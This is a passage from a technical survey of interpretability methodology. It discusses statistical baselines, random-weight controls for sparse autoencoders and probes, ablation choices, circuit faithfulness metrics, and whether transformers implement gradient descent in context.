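Here $b$ is zero, so $p$ is 1/201, or 0.005. If the model is no better than the baseline, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, including the top one, so the p-value can't be zero. Many people would report zero because they divide $b$ by $m$, an error Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. In their genetics example, with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

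The same thing can happen in a search through a network's heads. A standard correction for testing 1,200 heads divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 1,200. To reach the corrected threshold, a head needs at least 23,999 null scores of its own, all lower than its real score. It is practical to generate that many random matrices, but retraining a network that many times would take too much compute. Ten retrained networks cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

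If the researcher picked the best of many layers, the random matrices have to go through the same selection. Comparing every layer of one 24-layer network with every layer of another 24-layer network gives 576 scores. If these were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the highest score it produces. They found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the result.

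A small p-value shows that the match is better than the baseline, but not by how much. For that, one can calculate how far the score has moved from the null average towards the ceiling:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{null}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{null}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.62}{0.90 - 0.62} = 0.29$$

The simplified model covers 29 percent of the distance. Gröger and colleagues use a stricter version that takes the distance from a high percentile of the null scores, usually the 95th, to the measure's maximum. If the score at that percentile were 0.66, their formula would give 12 percent.

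These percentages are rough. Squaring all three scores, which compares shares of squared length instead of cosines, changes 29 percent to 25 percent. The percentage is also unstable when the null average is close to the ceiling, because a small error in either then changes it a lot.

The choice of baseline usually matters most. The same model would cover 78 percent of the distance if the baseline were Gaussian noise with an average score of zero.

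## What happens when reported matches are checked against untrained networks?

Several published findings about trained transformers look different once someone repeats the analysis on an untrained network. Equal scores on the two networks can have several explanations, and not all of them make the finding an illusion. Suppose a method detects the sentiment of film reviews with 80 percent accuracy in both a trained network and a random one. The method may give almost anything a score of 80 percent, in which case the score is no evidence about either network. The trained network may have no representation of sentiment. Or both networks may carry information about sentiment, because words like "awful" and "superb" enter both, and random weights don't erase the difference between them.

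A useful control is a network that cannot contain the information, such as one that receives noise instead of words. If accuracy stays at 80 percent, the method is at fault. If it drops to 50 percent, the random network's score reflects real structure, and the important measure is how much training added. Showing that the trained network lacks a feature requires a test that reliably finds the feature where it exists.

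### In-context learning as finetuning

Language models can often perform a new task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, such as reviews labelled positive or negative. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas finetuning uses gradient descent to adjust them on such examples. In 2023, Dai and colleagues argued that in-context learning and finetuning are closely related in GPT-style models, because examples in the prompt change the output of each attention layer much as finetuning on them would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-tested this claim in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), using the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and six datasets.

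The main measure compares three runs on a test question: without examples, with examples in the prompt, and after finetuning on the examples. In each layer, it subtracts the attention output of the first run from the outputs of the other two. The score is the cosine similarity between these two differences, averaged over layers. A second measure does the same for the attention scores before the softmax.

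Deutch and colleagues added two untrained baselines. One has entirely random weights. The other keeps the trained embeddings, unembeddings and layer normalisation but has random weights everywhere else. Neither can learn in context, because models acquire that ability during training.

| dataset | outputs: trained | outputs: trained embeddings only | outputs: untrained | attention scores: trained | attention scores: trained embeddings only | attention scores: untrained |
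|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained and the completely random network both have an average similarity of 0.09, and random layers with trained embeddings average 0.12. The trained model's similarity therefore gives no reason to think that it learned to imitate finetuning. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but for attention scores, the trained model leads on three of the five datasets. They also report no untrained results for the sixth dataset, on news topics, where the trained model's own scores were highest (0.18 and 0.50).

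Part of the original similarity came from the arithmetic. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length one before subtracting. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two unrelated random changes, each with three times the squared length of $z$. In a high-dimensional space all three are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between $r$ and $r'$ is about zero. By Pythagoras, $z+r$ and $z+r'$ are both twice as long as $z$. Scaling first turns the change $r$ into

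$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}$$

and turns $r'$ into the same expression with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both changes now contain $-z$, and their cosine is

$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|} = \frac{1}{4}$$

If the random changes make the output $s$ times as long, the cosine is $(s-1)/(2s)$. It is 0.15 when the changes are as long as $z$ and approaches 0.5 as they grow. In the trained model, leaving out the scaling lowered the average similarity over the six datasets from 0.19 to 0.10.

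These results remove the evidence for the claim without proving it false. Deutch and colleagues also argue against it on separate grounds. With examples in the prompt, a layer's output depends only on earlier layers, whereas finetuning changes each layer using gradients that also pass through later ones. When they finetuned each layer using only its own predictions, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. They caution that the increase may have unrelated causes, such as this method's larger updates. A looser correspondence, with gradient descent in only some layers, also remains possible. The claim that small transformers solve regression tasks by gradient descent is different, because that descent is on a simple function of the examples and not on the transformer's own weights.

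### Autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a replacement network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. Since there are tens of thousands of units, they have a language model write a description of each from texts that activate it. The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use that description to recognise where the unit is active.

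In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each model.

| version | embeddings | other weights |
|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | trained |
| re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
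| re-randomised completely | noise with matched mean and variance | noise with matched mean and variance |
| step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| control | new noise each time a token occurs | trained |

In the largest model, auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy showed broadly the same pattern. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

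The control shows that not everything scores highly. However, a token has a consistent vector in the random networks but not in the control. A random network turns the vector for "nature" into another vector that an autoencoder can still recognise, so some units respond to that word alone and are very easy to describe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes this objection, noting that all three random-network features in an appendix were single-token features. The commenter accepts the results as valid but attributes them partly to how the descriptions are produced and scored.

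Heap and colleagues' own data support the objection. They used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation is spread over different tokens. A unit that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise. The trained networks therefore contain something that the random ones lack, and the average auto-interpretability score does not detect it.

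It is less clear why random layers preserve so much structure. They may pass on sparse structure that is already in their input. Suppose an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of features, most of them zero, and $D$ maps them into fewer dimensions. A random matrix $W$ turns this into $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse features along new directions. But the architecture may also create some of the apparent structure, since when Heap and colleagues fed pure noise into a random MLP, the outputs were also fairly easy to describe with a few active units. They leave open which effect is larger in transformers.

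The type of data also affects this comparison. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that in language, rare words tend to coincide with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and a partly random autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each unit is active, and its decoder gives each unit a direction to add to the reconstruction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

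The table gives results for one design, BatchTopK, in layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probing tests how well the single best unit identifies a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some units can switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

| autoencoder | explained variance | probing | causal editing |
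|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The interpretability and editing scores come from the baseline whose decoder could change during training, and the probing score comes from the one whose decoder was frozen.

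Training can also change a direction more than the phrase "near its random start" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any unit is below $10^{-300}$, but that is for perfect alignment, and a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to edit a fact. Raising the minimum cosine with the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the limit from 0.6 to 0.31, and the editing score falls to 0.68.

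The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a small improvement over no edit, and the trained autoencoder's 0.72 is a substantial one. In layer 19, the trained autoencoder scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51, so probably none of them could edit much there.

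With three random seeds per version, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance, so it is too strong to say that the baselines as a group match them. The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, because largely random directions score 0.87. Anyone who cites a score of 0.90 as evidence of learned features has to explain why those directions score nearly as high.

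*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the measures themselves by repeating each evaluation five times on a single autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma. For a difference between two single scores to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one unit. A gap of 0.03 is therefore probably real for interpretability but could be noise for probing.

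Chanin also trained autoencoders that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the settings better than chance, and four of those just measured reconstruction. Scores on two others, which test whether removing certain units damages or corrects a classifier, could fall as an autoencoder trained longer. These results clearly reflect a fault in the measures, regardless of what the autoencoders learned.

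### When the true features are known

A trained autoencoder can score low because it missed a feature that the language model has, or score high without having found the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features, using artificial activations made from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of units and the correct average number of active ones, and counted a feature as recovered if some unit had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

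When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features in that case, while explaining about 67 percent of the variance.

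TopK keeps the same number of units active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. The other designs failed because they found a different way to reconstruct the activations, not because the task was impossible.

This success may not carry over to language models. On Gemma's activations, TopK autoencoders with frozen parts also came close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to the simple artificial data, but that explanation is incomplete because TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active units, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest unit was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. The Gemma results could also mean that the tests used there can't detect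 the difference between frozen and fully trained TopK autoencoders.

Heap and colleagues say their results do not show that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods rather than judging sparse autoencoders themselves.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case with BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights randomised.

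The experiment averaged the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, then found the main directions of variation in every layer. Several of these directions correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Even when there is no real correlation, about five in a hundred such tests pass that threshold by chance, and the demonstration was deliberately run without the correction for multiple tests that would remove these false positives.

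A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, also predicted sentiment from the same network's activations better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This is probably because an average over random activations still reflects which words were in the sentence. A correction for multiple tests would not remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. But it would be wrong to say that the network computes sentiment.

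The paper then compares trained networks with 100 random ones on three tasks:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the random versions of Pythia 160M kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, which fell to 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant.

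In the geography task, the embeddings supply most of the structure, and the trained layers add a little. The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because each probe learned 768 weights from about 900 sentences and may have been too noisy to detect what training added.

### What random layers can do

Random layers can even carry out algorithms if the embeddings suit them. In most of the baselines above, the embeddings were random or had been trained together with other layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) instead kept the layers random and fixed, and trained only the embeddings and unembeddings. They used two-layer transformers and varied the width, the length of the residual stream vectors.

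| task | random layers, width 1,024 | random layers, width 16 | fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| recognising balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random transformers solved all four tasks perfectly and developed patterns also found in fully trained networks. For modular addition, the number embeddings formed a circle, and in the marker task, the attention patterns resembled induction heads. Finding such a pattern in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training shaped the attention weights.

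The pattern is also not an artefact, because these random transformers solve the tasks. Zhong and Andreas think that training the embeddings steers the computation into a small subspace where the random layers already compute roughly what the task requires. They supported this by having random transformers imitate other small networks. The error rose sharply once the imitated network had more than about 16 dimensions.

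Transformers with random layers did worse than fully trained ones on other tasks. When tested on memorising arbitrary number pairs, a fully trained transformer got 80.5 percent right, while one with random layers got 4.5 percent. On TinyStories, one with random layers and a width of 512 wrote mostly grammatical but often nonsensical stories. Its loss was 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. The best fully trained models reached 1.35.

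In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) narrowed down which weights can stay random by freezing only the query and key weights and training everything else. These models still formed induction heads and found the right value in a marker task 97 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for ordinary transformers. Their loss on Wikipedia text was 3.07, compared with 2.78 for ordinary transformers. When Dong and colleagues instead fixed a random attention pattern that did not depend on the input, accuracy on the marker task fell to 11 percent and the loss rose to 3.73.

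Retrieval thus seems to require attention that responds to the input, but the query and key weights that produce this attention need not be learned, because the rest of the network can adapt to random ones. A network can retrieve information almost perfectly even if its query-key weights match none of the formulas that predict what a query-key matrix should contain, such as those of Im and colleagues.

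## How much of a component's effect does the simplified model reproduce?

Weights can do a component's job without matching any formula. To test whether a simplified model does that job, researchers put it in the component's place and measure how much the network's predictions change. Deleting some components makes almost no difference, so a small change may only mean that the component matters little. Researchers therefore compare the change with the damage from ablating the component. The effect explained is the share of this damage that the simplified model avoids. It is 100 percent if the network behaves exactly as before, zero if the simplified model does no better than ablation, and negative if it does worse.

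In 2023, McDougall and colleagues applied this test to head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, the head that lowers the probability of repeating a word.

### Restricting one attention head

Their explanation, copy suppression, has three steps. Given the text "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers copy "love" from the text as the predicted next word. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

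The head's weights fit this account. In the output-value table, 84.7 percent of tokens in the vocabulary are among the ten most suppressed when the head attends to them. McDougall's team built the query-key table by pairing predicted tokens with tokens in the text. In that table, the head attends most strongly to the predicted token for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary.

The researchers ran a control to test a simpler explanation for the second result. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions, so a head that attended to anything resembling its query would also pass. The control put ordinary token embeddings, passed through the first MLP layer, on both sides of the table. If simple matching explained the result, the match should have been at least as strong, but it was much weaker. Heads that attend to duplicates of the current token showed the opposite pattern.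 This control changes the inputs to the trained query-key matrix, rather than keeping the trained embeddings and replacing the matrix with a random one.

An ablation tests how much of the head's effect copy suppression accounts for by removing everything else the head does. It first restricts what the head writes, projecting the contribution from each position onto the unembedding direction of the token there and keeping only negative results. Attending to "love" can then only lower the logit for "love". The ablation also restricts which positions the head draws on. It keeps the contributions from the 5 percent of tokens in the text that the network is predicting most strongly at that point, and replaces the others with averages.

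The score compares this restricted head with mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean-ablated}}}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the KL divergence from the original predictions, averaged over web text similar to GPT-2's training data. Both interventions change only the head's direct contribution to the final logits, which accounts for most of the head's effect on the loss.

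| what the researchers restricted | effect explained |
|---|---|
| what the head writes | 81.1% |
| where the head looks | 95.2% |
| both | 76.9% |
| both, in the 1 percent of cases where ablation does most damage | 88.1% |

The first restriction alone removes 18.9 points of the effect, the second alone removes 4.8, and the two together remove 23.1. Most of the missing effect therefore comes from restricting what the head writes.

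### What the missing 23 percent may contain

Part of the loss probably comes from the head suppressing related words. In 42 percent of the cases that McDougall and colleagues examined, the word the head attended to was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In nine tenths of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" for "prisons". The two tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.52. At that similarity, if the head suppresses "prison" and the restriction allows only the "prisons" direction, about 27 percent (0.52 squared) of the squared length of the head's output remains. A slightly broader account in which the head suppresses a whole family of words might recover much of this loss.

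The 95.2 percent for attention comes from a more lenient test than it appears to, because the restriction only selects positions. The trained head still determines how much attention each selected position gets. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention using only the part of the query that lies along the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text. The effect explained fell to 25 percent, even though they left the head's output unrestricted. It rose to 61 percent when they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers. Something else in the query therefore has a large influence on how strongly the head attends. The researchers don't know what it represents, and they say they have not explained precisely when or how much the head suppresses.

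The score also depends on how one measures damage. It is 82 percent with the average change in loss instead of the KL divergence, but only 45 percent with the average absolute change. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so increases and decreases in loss largely cancel in a plain average. For example, suppose ablation changes the loss on two words by +3 and −1, and the restricted head changes it by +1 and −1. The net changes are 2 for ablation and 0 for the restricted head, so the score is 100 percent. The absolute changes add up to 4 and 2, so the score is 50 percent.

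As a baseline, McDougall's team applied the same restrictions to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50 percent. If a head without the mechanism would score 50 percent, then head 10.7's score of 76.9 percent is only about 54 percent of the way from there to a perfect score. This supports the claim that copy suppression is the head's main role, but less strongly than the 76.9 percent would without the baseline.

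### How the ablation sets the scale

Suppose that replacing a component with a simplified model changes the network's predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.01. If ablating the component changes them by 0.04, the simplified model explains 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75 percent, of the component's effect. If a harsher ablation changes them by 0.10, the same simplified model explains 90 percent.

Setting a component's output to zero is often disruptive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. The rest of the network has adapted to outputs that may all be far from zero. Mean ablation stays closer to the usual outputs. Resample ablation instead inserts the component's output from a different text.

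Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. It deletes information about the current text, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, replacing a component's output with one taken from a sentence about Paris may lead later layers to treat the current sentence as one about Paris. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network needs the component. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with a constant, using gradient descent to find the one that damages predictions least. No replacement that ignores the current text can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

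"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares ways of ablating components in GPT-2 small when the model must predict "Mary" at the end of a sentence about John and Mary's trip to the store. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the ablation damage normally used as the denominator, when calculating how much of a component's effect a simplified model reproduces, comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model.

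If the ratio for mean ablation held for head 10.7 and the restricted head's error stayed the same, the effect explained would fall from 76.9 percent to 1 − 0.231/0.33, or 30 percent. This figure is only illustrative, because the ratio comes from a single task and varies between components. The restricted head also uses averages for the contributions it discards, so better constants would probably reduce its error too.

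*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests circuits with mean ablation, setting everything outside the circuit to its average. The paper acknowledges that this test is much easier to pass than causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as interchangeable. But it argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because implausible activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument is reasonable for circuits, where damage outside the circuit counts against the explanation. It doesn't apply to the effect explained, because ablating the component sets the denominator there, and any extra damage raises the score.

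The denominator can also be too small, because other heads partly compensate for an ablation. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, head 10.7 and a similar head in the next layer had less to suppress. These two heads supplied 39 percent of the compensation, and backup heads that started copying the name supplied much of the rest. Ablating a copying head therefore understates its importance, and a simplified model of that head would get a lower score for the same error. Ablating one head at a time is also a poor way to find the backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking based on single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75 at finding them, depending on the ablation method, where chance is 0.5. A ranking that took account of which other heads were already ablated scored at least 0.94 with all four methods.

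### Why a circuit can score more than 100 percent

Researchers who study circuits usually report a related score called faithfulness. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For the sentence about John and Mary, the behaviour is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues discovered the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full network's logit difference.

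Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes. Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position in the sentence than when treating positions separately. Some combinations produced scores above 100 percent or below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

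A score above 100 percent is possible because some components work against the answer. Head 10.7, for example, lowers the logit of "Mary" once earlier heads have predicted it. A circuit without such components can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full network does. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives the same explanation for circuits made of single neurons. A score above 100 percent is a failure to imitate the network, but in an average it can offset a score below 100 percent. A circuit that scores 150 percent on one prompt and 50 percent on another has a mean faithfulness of 100 percent. The effect explained doesn't have this problem when researchers measure it by KL divergence, which counts any departure from the original network as an error.

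The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts.

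Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a version of faithfulness that also subtracts the score of a fully ablated network:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{ablated})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{ablated})}$$

Their scores range from −0.47 to 1.25 in one set of experiments. For one version of a task, the fully ablated network did almost as well as the intact one, so the score's denominator, which is the difference between the two, was close to zero. Resampling the test prompts alone could change that version's score by about 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6 for the other versions. The researchers excluded that version.

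High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms, which couldn't be detected from the mixed circuit's scores alone.

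Ablations can legitimately disagree when they test different tasks. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries information about each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact because the positions are the same in every input, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Earlier researchers had used resampling in three automatic search methods but compared the results with the circuit defined by zero ablation, and none of the methods had fully recovered it. When the comparison used the circuit defined by resampling, and two of the methods were adapted to ablate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

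Mean ablation leaves the constant part of head 10.7's output in place, so the 76.9 percent figure covers only the part that varies with the text.

### Comparing outputs alone

Sometimes a simplified model describes a whole network's predictions, so there is no single component to replace. For *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on artificial languages. A random machine with up to 12 hidden states generates each language by emitting symbols as it moves between them. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language. The test languages are new, so the network has to learn their rules from the prompt.

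A 12-layer transformer might predict the next symbol in at least two ways. A 3-gram model finds earlier occurrences of the last two symbols in the prompt and counts what followed them. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them. The table gives the average total variation distance between each candidate's predictions and the transformer's.

| candidate | distance from the transformer |
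|---|---|
| n-gram counts combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch | 0.31 |
| true probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

The last row makes the second more informative. This transformer is closer to the 3-gram model than to the truth, which suggests that the two agree partly because they share some mistakes, and not only because both are accurate. The best match learned from the artificial languages, not from the transformer's outputs, so its low distance isn't the result of imitation. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model, which uses only the last symbol, than to a 3-gram model (0.20 compared with 0.25).

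A distance of 0.21 is still large, and even identical outputs would establish only weak equivalence. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked inside an eight-layer transformer and found a head that attends to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. The head did not seem to favour positions where the machine had been in the same hidden state, although one would expect it to if the network were reconstructing the machine.

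They then wrote this attention rule by hand and added it to several kinds of network as extra layers. On natural text, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6.7 percent. The computation is evidently useful, but this test doesn't measure how much of the trained head's effect the rule reproduces. Measuring that would require replacing the head with the rule.

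### Is the leftover error noise?

An average error doesn't show whether the simplified model leaves out something the network relies on. If the simplified model is deterministic, its errors aren't strictly random, because the same input always gives the same error. The useful comparison is between its errors and random errors of equal size.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions changed the network's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This made the autoencoders' errors look especially harmful.

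Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the network is more sensitive to changes in those directions. If only 77 of the 768 directions mattered, a completely random error would have about a tenth of its squared length in them, while an error that resembles real activations might have nearly all of it there. When they instead used the difference between two real activations as the random direction, or between two artificial ones with the same covariance, the damage was generally close to that caused by the autoencoder. The two matched well in layer 6, but how closely they matched varied considerably between layers.

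Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite this work as showing that the effect disappears, a somewhat stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim made. Even if the effect does disappear, that only means the errors are no more harmful than realistic variation. The errors can still have structure, and Engels et al. found a good deal of it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On held-out activations, a linear function of the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder, and similar functions predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the errors' squared length. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

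The part of an autoencoder's error that a linear function can't predict seems harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew, when the number of active units was held fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. Like the predictable part, it increased the network's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

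*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions against treating all leftover error as undiscovered features. Some of it may be structure that a sparse list of features for a single layer represents badly, and some may come from imperfect fitting. The survey also notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, including unexplained variance and the share of a circuit's influence that passes through the errors, so knowing the percentage for one tells us little about the others.

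For copy suppression, the largest leftover errors mostly involve capitalised words. In the version of the stricter attention test that explained 61 percent, McDougall and colleagues found that 57 of 6,000 predictions had a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than capitalised words occur in ordinary text. They suspect that the head was still suppressing copies in these cases, and that their simplified query did not capture which word the network was about to repeat.

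## Do transformers that match gradient descent carry it out?

Akyürek and colleagues compared a transformer's predictions with those of several algorithms, but there has been a longer dispute about one of them, gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that transformers trained on small regression problems learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent on a small linear model, rather than on their own weights as in the finetuning claim. Von Oswald's team first wrote weights by hand for an attention layer that carries out this gradient descent exactly, then checked whether training finds the same weights.

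### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a query $x_q$ without a label. A linear model predicts $Wx$. Its loss on the examples, and the change in $W$ from one gradient step, are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

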